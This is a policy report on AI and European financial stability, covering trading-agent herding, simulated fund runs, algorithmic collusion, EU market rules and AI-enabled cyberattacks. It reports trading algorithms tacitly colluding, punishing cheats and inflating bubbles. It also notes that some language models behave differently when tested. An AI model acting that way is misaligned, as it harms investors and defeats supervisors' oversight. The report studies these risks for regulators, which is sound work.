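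More capable models behaved more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so a supervisor could not assume banks were safe just because they bought from different suppliers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar measurement from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

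Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when the models did more of the trading, so the models' similar behaviour was useful as long as they had good information.

The comments became harmful when the researchers fed every model eight per round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

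The test was very harsh because every agent received the same false story in every round, and in the worst case the market contained only copies of one model. Real funds differ in their information, clients and risk limits. The experiment is evidence that a shared mistake can turn stabilising traders into destabilising ones, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a European exchange.

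### A run on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, studied investors who must decide whether to leave an investment fund. The paper gives the authors' own views. In the experiment, 30 of a fund's 50 investors can withdraw 1 today or wait for a later payment. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays receives:

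(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2θ

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the economy. The table shows what happens when θ is 0.6.

| Other investors who leave | Payment for staying | Payment for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor should therefore stay if fewer than 20 others leave, and leave otherwise. When θ is below 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do, and when θ is above about 0.77, staying is always best. Between those values, everyone can do well by staying, but investors who fear a run may leave and cause one.

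The researchers first gave the decision to Q-learning algorithms, which start with no prior information and learn by trial and reward. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. It usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random. Over 500,000 rounds, the 30 algorithms learned to act together, and all of them left when θ was below about 0.56.

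The algorithms made much worse choices when the researchers made θ the probability that the fund would pay out at all. Staying was worth the same on average as before, but they now nearly always left, even when the economy was so strong that staying was best whatever others did.

The cause was how they learned from bad luck. Each time an algorithm stayed and received nothing, it cut its estimate of the value of staying by 10%. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody else leaves and the algorithm correctly values staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row reduce the estimate to about 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. The chance of five defaults in any given five tries is about 1 in 3,000, but over so many rounds it is bound to happen. The algorithm then leaves and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct the mistake.

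Language models did better. The researchers gave the same written description of the fund to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The copies worked out average payments correctly and were almost unaffected by the risk of default. But for middling values of θ, some left and others stayed because they reasoned differently about what the other investors would do. When each copy instead received slightly different private information about the economy, they all adopted the same kind of rule, leaving only if their information was bad enough.

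Thirty copies of one model could therefore disagree, although Ross and colleagues found that even different models acted alike. The results probably differed because a shared news story pushed the models in the simulated market in one direction, whereas the description of the fund didn't favour any particular belief about the others. Using the same model seems most dangerous when all the agents also receive the same news.

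Neither result shows how likely a real run is. The language models were given the payment formula and made a single decision without seeing anyone else leave. A firm would also probably notice in testing that its algorithm withdrew from healthy funds. The study still gives supervisors a reason to ask what kind of AI a firm uses, because the two kinds failed in different ways.

### Algorithms that learn to coordinate

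Traders who know that an asset is underpriced face a dilemma, because buying it pushes up its price. In a simplified example, two traders know that an asset is worth €12 more than its price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by €1.

| Units bought by the two traders | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competing) | €8 | €16 each |
| 3 and 3 (acting as a cartel) | €6 | €18 each |
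| 4.5 and 3 (one cheats) | €7.50 | €20.25 for the cheat, €13.50 for the other |

Both traders earn more if they hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. When they hold back, other investors lose out because the price reflects less of what the traders know. Regulators have generally assumed that people can't keep up such an arrangement without talking to each other.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning algorithms can collude. They put two of them in a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random, long-term investors who paid little attention to news, and a market maker who set the price. The algorithms could not communicate and remembered only the previous round's price and value. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither algorithm had changed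 its strategy for a million rounds.

When there was little random trading, the algorithms earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, around three quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's profit. They also seemed to punish cheating. If an unexpected order moved the price noticeably, both algorithms traded aggressively for about two rounds and then resumed their earlier restraint. They ignored very small moves. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that it had depended on detecting cheating.

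When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms also earned extra profits, but through a learning error. An aggressive trade sometimes coincided with an unlucky random order and lost a lot of money, and the algorithm then stopped trying such trades. Much the same error caused the run on the ECB researchers' fund. Goldstein calls this case "artificial stupidity" and the case with little random trading "artificial intelligence".

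Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because, by the Wharton paper's own account, there was no agreement, communication or intent. The dispute is partly about wording, but it matters for the law, and experimental evidence also supports Brown.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for one round and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders held back nearly as much as a cartel would, but the rival did not react to the cheating, which was profitable. With less random trading the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This contradicts Dou and colleagues less than it seems to, because Tran and Yu's market had no inattentive long-term investors. Dou and colleagues had also found that without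 many such investors, the algorithms held back only because of the learning error.

Language models rarely punished cheating either. When Tran and Yu tested nine in a price-setting game without training them for it, only one clearly did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that in a similar game, two language models raised prices by 22% and three by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination. The danger is therefore probably greatest where a few specialist firms with similar software do most of the trading, and smaller in shares that thousands of investors trade.

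Dou and colleagues' algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which would take between about eight months and 1,600 years at one round per second, day and night. A firm could train its algorithm much faster in a simulator, but the algorithm would then learn to coordinate with simulated rivals, and real ones might behave differently.

Goldstein argued that such experiments are quite credible as evidence about real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning table but a less safe assumption for advanced language models, some of which behave differently in tests, according to evidence Breeden mentioned. The larger problem is that the simulated market may not resemble a real one, which has more traders, changing rules and competitors who replace an algorithm that stops making money.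 Dou and colleagues describe their work more modestly, as a qualitative proof of concept.

Goldstein's newer work is more worrying for financial stability. It models algorithms that can plan ahead and adds momentum traders, who buy because a price is rising. When good news arrives, the algorithms buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. The momentum traders follow, and the algorithms sell to them before the price falls back. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that this strategy is harder to sustain than holding back, because each algorithm is tempted to abandon the plan once a bubble has formed. The algorithms still learned the strategy when there were enough momentum traders. The bubbles it creates could cause losses large enough to spread, whereas holding back makes a market less efficient.

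### Speed in markets with few buyers

Adrian was concerned about the speed of trading. Generative AI lets firms write, test and deploy trading strategies faster, and withdraw them sooner when they perform poorly. He thought the fast, automated trading seen in shares and currencies might therefore spread to assets that trade less often, such as many corporate bonds.

Fast selling is more dangerous there because it takes time to find buyers. Suppose investors will normally buy €10 million of a company's bonds per day at close to the current price, and ten funds want to sell €5 million each. If the funds spread their sales over a week, the market can absorb them. If their agents all try to sell within ten minutes, they will be able to sell most of the bonds only at a much lower price, which could start a wider round of forced sales.

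Faster trading can also help in such markets, for instance if agents find buyers a human trader would not have thought to call. Adrian expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times and worried mainly about times of stress.

### What EU law requires

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that places its own orders meets this definition. An agent that only recommends trades for a person to approve generally doesn't, even if the person approves nearly all of them.

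An investment firm that trades this way must notify its national authority, which can ask for details of its strategies, limits and tests. A more detailed regulation, usually called RTS 6, tells firms what controls they need:

- Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must test that it behaves as intended and does not contribute to disorderly trading.
- Automatic limits must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price.
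- Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- The firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every trading venue.

A case from May 2022 shows why several layers of safeguards are useful. A Citigroup trader in London, where the rules are very similar to the EU's, meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked more than half of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

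Trading venues must also be able to halt or restrict trading in an instrument when its price moves sharply in a short time, and they can cut off a member and cancel its orders. If the most important market for a share halts trading in it, that market must inform the authorities, which then decide whether other venues should stop too.

The Market Abuse Regulation bans trades and orders that give misleading signals or push a price to an artificial level, and the ban explicitly covers algorithmic strategies. EU countries must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks it at no less than €15 million or 15% of annual turnover.

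These duties apply whatever technology a firm uses, so they cover AI trading agents even though the AI Act does not list trading as high-risk. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rated academic designs for trading agents and found that none included the controls that market rules require.

AI makes the testing duty harder to meet. A language model may respond to a new headline in ways that testing didn't reveal, and its supplier may update it without the trading firm noticing. A Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning after launch gradually diverges from the version the firm tested.

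### Where the safeguards stop

The table compares the rules with the dangers above.

| Danger | Firm's tests and kill switch | Venue's trading halt | Ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty agent floods a market with orders | Built for this | Limits the damage | May apply |
| Many agents sell on the same news | Each agent can pass its own tests | Pauses the fall | Honest selling is legal |
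| Algorithms hold back and share the profits | The algorithms work as intended | No sudden price move to stop | Hard to apply |
| Algorithms create a bubble together | Surveillance may detect it | Helps only if prices move fast | Applies, but is hard to prove |
| Agents rush to sell private loans | Mostly don't apply | No venue to halt | Usually doesn't apply |

Testing one firm's agent can't reveal herding, because a fall in the whole market depends on what the other firms' agents do. The EU also has no way to turn off a faulty AI model everywhere traders use it. An authority can act against a firm that breaks the rules, and trading venues can halt instruments one at a time, but someone would first have to find out which firms use the model. The EU has no automatic halt for the whole share market like the one in the United States, where all exchanges pause when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in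 a day.

The AI Act contains the closest thing the EU has to an off switch for a model. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine the developer if it refuses. But that procedure would be far too slow for a crash that lasts minutes, and withdrawing the model would take it away from hospitals and schools as well as traders.

Protection is also weaker away from exchanges. Many bond trades are private deals between a fund and a dealer, so there is no order book to freeze. The ban on market manipulation covers such a deal if the bond also trades on a venue, but it normally doesn't cover private loans that aren't traded on any venue. Investment fund managers are mostly exempt from the algorithmic trading rules unless they are members of a trading venue. If a manager's AI agent decides to sell and passes the order to a broker, the broker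 needs a kill switch, but the manager may not need one.

### When nobody intended it

Goldstein thinks regulators may have to change their approach because they have always looked for communication or intent, and algorithms can coordinate without either. For the EU, this argument is more convincing for collusion than for manipulation.

The Market Abuse Regulation does not generally require proof of intent. If a firm's agent pushes a price to an artificial level, the firm can be fined even though nobody told the agent to do so. Intent matters mainly for criminal penalties. Blame is harder to assign when several firms contribute to the distortion. If five firms' algorithms each buy a fifth of what it takes to create a bubble, an authority has to show that each firm's own trades were likely to distort the price.

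Two algorithms that merely hold back trade on correct information and send no false signal, so the manipulation ban hardly applies to them. EU competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, but it lets each company adapt independently to what its rivals do. Algorithms that learned separately to be cautious might therefore break neither law. That could change if the firms had knowingly bought the same software to avoid competing.

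Adrian added that authorities may struggle even to notice such behaviour, because strategies change quickly and are hard to monitor in real time. Profits alone would not be enough evidence, since Tran and Yu found that algorithms can earn as much as a cartel without anyone enforcing it. Their method, which forces one trader to cheat in a copy of the market, could help, but a supervisor would need working copies of several competitors' algorithms to use it.

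### Would market-wide guardrails work?

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues mentioned circuit breakers as a way to curb excessive selling.

Trading halts can work. During the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in the main S&P 500 futures contract gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. A longer pause could help in the situation Ross and colleagues simulated, because people could check whether the story behind the selling was true.

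China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. Investors who feared being trapped hurried to sell before the limit was reached, which pushed the index closer to it. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rules. AI agents could learn to anticipate a halt in the same way, and would do so faster.

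A halt can also move the selling elsewhere. A fund that needs cash by the evening and can't sell its technology shares may sell government bonds instead. Halting every market at once would prevent this but would also leave the fund unable to pay what it owes.

Switching off one AI model across the market has further problems. A kill switch cancels orders but does not remove a fund's existing risks, so a fund that relied on an agent to manage them would suddenly have to do so without it. If the agents had been buying, switching them off could make the fall in prices worse. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the models kept prices close to their true value as long as their information was good, so a switch would be useful only if somebody could quickly tell that the model was wrong.

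Breeden also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. An agent's objective might, for example, penalize selling into a falling market. But an agent managing €1 billion hardly affects a large market by holding back, while its clients bear the full loss if others keep selling. Fund managers also have a duty to act in their investors' interest. Few would accept such a goal voluntarily, so it would probably have to be mandatory for everyone. Even then, a firm could evade the rule by having a person place the order.

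Her proposal for stress simulations has fewer drawbacks, because a failed simulation harms nobody. The Bank of England has already run exercises in which financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what the others did. Agents would make it possible to repeat such an exercise thousands of times and test a trading halt before anyone relies on it.

The Bank is working on this with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to see what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June and had no results yet. Its poster lists a proof-of-concept report among the planned outputs, along with experiments on how agents amplify stress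 and which interventions change their behaviour. The project's findings will apply to real markets only as far as the simulated managers resemble the agents that firms use.

None of this fully resolves Adrian's doubt about less liquid markets. A circuit breaker interrupts continuous trading, but many private loans go weeks or months without a trade. Longer notice periods for withdrawals, which the ECB already wants for funds with such assets, are probably more useful. They give a fund time to find buyers, however quickly its investors' agents decide to withdraw.

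## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the EU's resilience rules

A cyberattack can stop a bank from making payments even when its loans are sound and markets are calm. Lagarde named this as the danger from AI in her July interview. In November she called it her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

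EU law covers AI-enabled cyberattacks more directly than most of the other dangers that officials raised in Sintra. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, trading venues and most other financial firms to fix weaknesses in their computer systems, report serious incidents, test their defences and oversee their technology suppliers. But AI models can now find flaws faster than banks can repair them, and a stricter law would not by itself give banks more engineers or better software.

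### Why Lagarde named this risk

Lagarde was mainly worried about how fast AI models were improving, and test results support her concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average. A few months later, the latest models could complete every step on the same budget. Their developers had trained them to write good code, so models trained specifically to find flaws could be even better.

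By May, Britain's finance ministry, the Bank of England and the FCA had reached a similar view. They said that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

There is much less evidence of damage to banks. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities found relatively few cybersecurity incidents in their June report on major technology incidents, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reported in November that malicious acts also made up only a small share of major incidents at euro area banks. These findings are reassuring about banks' existing defences, but past incidents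 are a poor guide to attacks with models that have existed only since the spring of 2026.

### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

Suppose a hundred banks use the same program to send payments, and its maker releases a patch to fix a flaw. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, then write code to attack any bank that hasn't yet installed the patch. This used to take experts days or weeks, but the ESRB says frontier models can do it in well under a day.

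Each bank must then choose between installing the patch at once, which may break something else, and testing it first, which leaves the bank open to attack in the meantime.

The choice gets harder as the number of flaws grows. In a hypothetical example, a bank can test and install 20 urgent patches a week and normally receives 15. If AI raises the number it receives to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a week. After ten weeks, 100 patches are waiting, and a new one has to wait five weeks. The bank could skip the tests, but if one untested patch in a hundred causes an outage, it would have one about every three weeks.

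Shared software makes it more likely that many banks will fail at once. If each of a hundred banks has a 1% chance of a serious attack in a given month, and the attacks are unrelated, the chance that ten or more are attacked in the same month is less than one in ten million. If instead the only danger is a 1% chance that a supplier they all share fails, the chance that all hundred are affected at once is 1%. The average number of affected banks is the same in both cases, so a supervisor looking at one bank at a time would see no difference.

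A shared failure can happen without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the largest US companies over $5 billion. Banks that rush to install hundreds of patches risk similar outages on a smaller scale.

An interruption spreads through payments because banks use the money they receive to pay others. When ransomware hit the US brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC in November 2023, the firm could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally. It reportedly owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, which settled its trades, until its parent sent money. The market coped with one firm's outage, but coping would have been much harder if several large dealers had stopped on the same day. Payment and settlement systems are a greater worry than most banks because their users can't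 easily switch to another system.

Customers may also lose confidence. Someone who can't see their balance for three days may move their savings as soon as the bank reopens, even if no money is missing. The ESRB described a hypothetical case in which criminals attack small banks and crypto firms, and customers of other small banks move their deposits to large ones as a precaution. In its most severe case, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information, then leaks the AI model it used so that criminals can join in. The ESRB did not estimate how likely either case was.

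In *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*, Bank of Finland governor Rehn pointed out that financial stability work has traditionally concentrated on matters such as banks' capital and debts. Capital can absorb the cost of a cyberattack but can't restart a payment system.

### The ESRB's warning

The ESRB, which Lagarde chairs, adopted a formal warning on 25 June, the day after her interview, and published the warning on 7 July. Its board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

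The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers". These buffers are the days or weeks banks used to have between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but to give attackers the advantage for the next few years. It says there is currently "no fully effective mitigation framework" for attacks that hit many institutions at once.

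The ESRB was also concerned about three inequalities:

- The leading AI developers are mostly outside the EU, so European firms may get the best models late or lose access to them.
- Attackers can use a new model immediately, while banks have to test changes, keep services running and follow regulations.
- Large institutions can afford specialists and security tools that small ones can't.

The ESRB's warning is "of a general nature" and does not name specific addressees that must reply. *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* (Campagne, 2026) describes it as addressed to supervisory authorities, and most of its requests are for them. The ESRB asks them to give cyber risk enough priority, ensure that payment and settlement systems are well protected, and check that firms' boards are committed and have planned and paid for their defences. It also wants the EU to secure timely access to new models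 and build up its own expertise.

The warning contains no dates or budgets apart from a deadline the ECB had set for banks, so it will be hard to tell whether anyone has followed it. It also proposes no changes to DORA, which it describes as a "comprehensive framework", and so treats the problem mainly as one of implementing existing law quickly enough. The three EU supervisory authorities supported the warning and said they were working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of firms under the existing rules, Regulation Tomorrow reported.

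### The ECB's letter and its test of 109 banks

The ECB can demand more from the banks it supervises. Also on 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to all their chief executives asking for an action plan by 31 October. According to A&O Shearman, each plan had to set out measures, the people responsible, resources and dates.

In the short term, the ECB wanted banks to list all their technology, reduce what attackers can reach from the internet, patch faster and watch their networks more closely. They also had to check their budgets, staff and suppliers. In the longer term, it wanted them to replace old systems, divide their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and practise recovering from very fast attacks. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February.

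Lagarde had announced the letter in Venice, where she also mentioned a severe cyberattack scenario that the ECB had tested on 109 banks. Stan described the attack as "AI-powered". The figure of 109 banks matches the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, whose scenario did not depend on AI.

That test measured how well banks could recover from a cyberattack, so the ECB told them to assume that all their protective measures had failed and that the attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. Every bank answered questions about how it would manage the crisis, keep its most important services running and restore its data. A group of 28 banks also had to carry out a real recovery exercise, and supervisors visited them to check the results. The test had no pass mark and did not directly change banks' capital requirements. The ECB found that banks generally had plans for such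 an attack but still needed to improve them.

Lagarde said in June that banks had addressed most of the weaknesses. But the ECB's next annual review of banks found deficiencies in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Both can be true, because a bank can fix the problems from one exercise and still have outdated servers or too few security staff. The 2024 test also assumed an attack on one bank at a time, so it is weak evidence of how banks would recover if they all needed the same outside experts at once.

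EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that by early December the banks had submitted their plans and the ECB was reviewing them. The ECB intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

### What DORA requires of financial firms

DORA's first requirements cover a firm's own systems. The board is responsible for technology risk and can't pass that responsibility on to the IT department or a supplier. The firm has to know which systems support its critical services, protect them, detect intrusions, and have plans for restoring services and data. More detailed rules require the firm to run automated scans of those systems for known flaws at least weekly and to set its own deadlines for installing patches. Small firms have lighter duties.

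After an incident, the firm must judge whether it is major, based on factors such as the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the loss of data. If it is, the firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of that decision, and no later than 24 hours after noticing the incident. It must send an update within three days of the first notice and a final report about a month later. Firms can also voluntarily report a serious threat before it has caused any harm.

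Firms must test the systems behind their critical services at least once a year. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing about every three years, in which hired experts try to break into live systems as real attackers would. Only a few people at the firm know about the test. Unlike a questionnaire, it can show how a bank responds under pressure.

Finally, DORA covers suppliers. A bank has to keep a register of its technology contracts. For critical services, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for leaving that supplier. These duties address a weakness, since about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider. However, the ESRB warned that the registers may not capture dependencies further down the supply chain, such as free software built into a supplier's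 product. Some financial firms don't have to keep a register.

### EU oversight of critical suppliers

A bank has little power over a company the size of Microsoft. DORA therefore lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The authorities consider how much damage a supplier's failure would cause, how many important institutions depend on it and how easily those institutions could replace it.

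The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the software companies SAP and IBM, and Bloomberg, which sells financial data. Others run data centres and telephone networks or provide IT services. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, Europe's main AI developer. But Google and Microsoft also develop AI, and banks often use other companies' models through the large cloud providers, so the oversight covers some of the companies through which banks get AI. The list also omitted CrowdStrike, despite the outage of 2024.

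The authorities have to update the list every year, so they could add an AI developer once enough banks depended on it. But designation would address only the risk that the developer fails the banks that use its models, and criminals can attack a bank with a model it has never bought. The AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful models are more relevant to that danger.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and require a report on what the supplier has done about earlier findings. If the supplier refuses, it faces a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 billion, the fine would be up to €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months.

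The lead authority can only recommend that the supplier repair its systems, and the supplier has 60 days to agree or explain why it won't. If the supplier ignores a serious risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is of limited use because a bank that suddenly had to leave its cloud provider could suffer much the same disruption as in an attack.

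### Why fast attacks strain these rules

The table compares the speed of an AI-assisted attack with the main intervals in DORA and with the time researchers often give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it.

| Event | Typical interval or limit |
|---|---|
| Attack code made from a new patch with a frontier model | Less than a day |
| First report of a major incident | 24 hours at most |
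| Scan of critical systems for known flaws | At least weekly |
| Supplier's answer to a recommendation | 60 days |
| Time for a software maker to fix a reported flaw | Often 90 days |
| General test of critical systems | At least yearly |
| Imitated attack on live systems | About every three years |

These intervals are a smaller weakness than they appear, because banks must protect their systems every day and DORA allows them to patch within the hour or test every week. The simulated attack every three years was never meant to find each new flaw. But a clean test result now goes out of date much sooner, and a supervisor who relies on one may think a bank is safer than it is.

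Supplier contracts are slower to change. A bank can't patch software that belongs to its supplier, and an agreement signed in 2024 may give the supplier weeks to do so. In its letter, the ECB asked banks to obtain terms that allow faster repairs. A small bank is unlikely to get them from a large cloud provider, and a few volunteers maintain many free software packages, so the bank has no supplier to negotiate with.

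Regulation also slows defenders somewhat. DORA requires firms to test and approve system changes in a controlled way, with a quicker procedure for emergencies. The ESRB acknowledged that such rules keep systems stable but may delay defences. If a bank faces thirty emergencies every week, it may have to use the quicker procedure all the time and lose the protection that testing provides.

The ECB returned to this imbalance on 16 November in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, by Wendelborn and three co-authors (2026), a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review*. They argued that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on using them and take longer to make decisions, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Their data on attacks are weaker than this argument.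 The database covers publicly reported attacks that have a political side or affect critical infrastructure, and leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Part of the recorded rise since 2023 may also come from broader rules on which attacks to include.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require software makers to deal with flaws throughout the life of their products, but it does not fully apply until December 2027. Many people in finance may not want to wait that long. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

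### Access to the strongest models

A bank with access to a frontier model can search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. This is why Lagarde said those who can test such tools are "better able to protect themselves" and thought Europe was "on the back foot".

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cyber models to selected organisations in the spring of 2026, fearing that criminals would misuse them. Most of the first institutions with access were American. The ECB called large banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos, where it planned to encourage US lenders with access to the model to share their findings with European banks that lacked it, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

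Sharing helps with software that many banks use, because a flaw one bank finds gets patched for everyone. It does little for programs a bank wrote itself, which no American bank has reason to examine. Being excluded may therefore have hurt European banks most where they use old payment software they wrote themselves.

The developers later gave some EU institutions access, though not in every member state. In June the US government temporarily restricted Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. The ESRB noted that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to make sure it complied. The restriction showed that a European bank can lose an important defensive tool overnight because of a decision in Washington. When *Les Échos* asked Lagarde about it, she called for an international framework.

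Restrictions also protect European banks by keeping the models from attackers, but according to the ECB's November feature, this protection may not last long. Four months after Mythos's release in April, Chinese models matched it on simpler cybersecurity tests, although only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones. The Chinese models are generally much cheaper, and anyone can download and modify many of them, so a developer can't cut off a criminal who already has a copy.

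Four months is very little time for a large bank, as the ECB's July letter gave banks nearly that long just to write their plans. Early access is therefore valuable mainly to banks that can fix flaws quickly, because a bank with a backlog of 100 patches would learn about more flaws than it could fix.

### Recovering from an attack that succeeds

If some attacks will succeed whatever banks do, fast recovery matters as much as good defence. In Sintra, Breeden raised three possibilities: one bank could run another's basic functions, banks could keep separate back-up systems, or they could prepare to rebuild their systems from scratch.

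The first would let customers withdraw cash and receive their wages while their own bank was offline. Another bank would need a recent copy of their balances in a format it could read, and enough staff and computing power to serve the extra customers. The banks would also have to agree beforehand who pays for errors and fraud. US banks already do part of this through Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which they store protected copies of account data in a common format every night. A European version would be expensive, competitors might be reluctant to hand over customer data, and the copies would be an attractive target for attackers.

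A separate back-up system could take over sooner, without another bank's help. DORA already requires firms to restore data on systems separate from the damaged ones, but building one that can run payments by itself is a larger project. It has to use different software, because a copy of the main system would have the same flaws. The bank would have to maintain and patch two systems, one of which it would rarely use.

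Rebuilding from scratch is the last resort when a bank no longer trusts any of its computers. The bank needs clean backups of its software and data, and must know when the attackers got in. If they got in three months ago, last night's backup may contain their hidden programs, while a backup from before the attack lacks three months of transactions. Staff would have to reconstruct those from other records. This could take weeks, and few banks could keep their customers' trust for that long without one of the other two arrangements.

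The three ideas therefore work best together, which makes them even more expensive. It would make sense to start with the services people need within a day or two, such as card payments and wages, and leave mortgage applications until later.

The weaker firms that Adrian was concerned about in Sintra would find this hardest to afford, because much of the cost of security is the same for a small firm as for a large one. A €10 million programme would take 0.1% of the annual income of a bank earning €10 billion, but 10% for a bank earning €100 million. The ECB's letter went only to large banks, although A&O Shearman expected national supervisors to ask smaller ones for similar plans. Smaller banks would still need a way to pay for the work. The ESRB suggested building on existing industry schemes so that firms could use frontier models for defence together, which would spread the fixed costs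 and give small banks access to specialists they couldn't hire on their own.

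## Proposals for faster and more international rule-making, and the case against them

The EU took about 40 months to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law, while the ECB gave banks less than four months to write plans to counter AI-enabled attacks. Officials who worry about this gap have suggested several remedies. Rathi wants regulators to apply broad rules while staying in close contact with firms, Breeden thinks AI agents may need new forms of governance, and Lagarde wants an international agreement. Critics think Europe has already legislated too much.

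### How far AI moves while a law is made

The doubling times that Breeden quoted in Sintra come from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR looks at the software tasks a model completes about half the time and measures how long a skilled person would need for them. If that length doubles every *d* months, then over *m* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(*m* / *d*)

By this formula, the length of the tasks models can manage would grow about 50-fold over the AI Act's 40 months at the 2019 rate (doubling every seven months) and about 1,000-fold at the 2024 rate (doubling every four months). If models could manage one-minute tasks when the Commission proposed the law, later ones would manage 50-minute tasks by the end of that period in the first case and 17-hour tasks in the second. The table applies the same formula to some other procedures.

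| Procedure | Length | Growth at the 2019 rate | Growth at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' cyber plans for the ECB | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| The 2026 amendment to the AI Act | 8 months | 2 times | 4 times |
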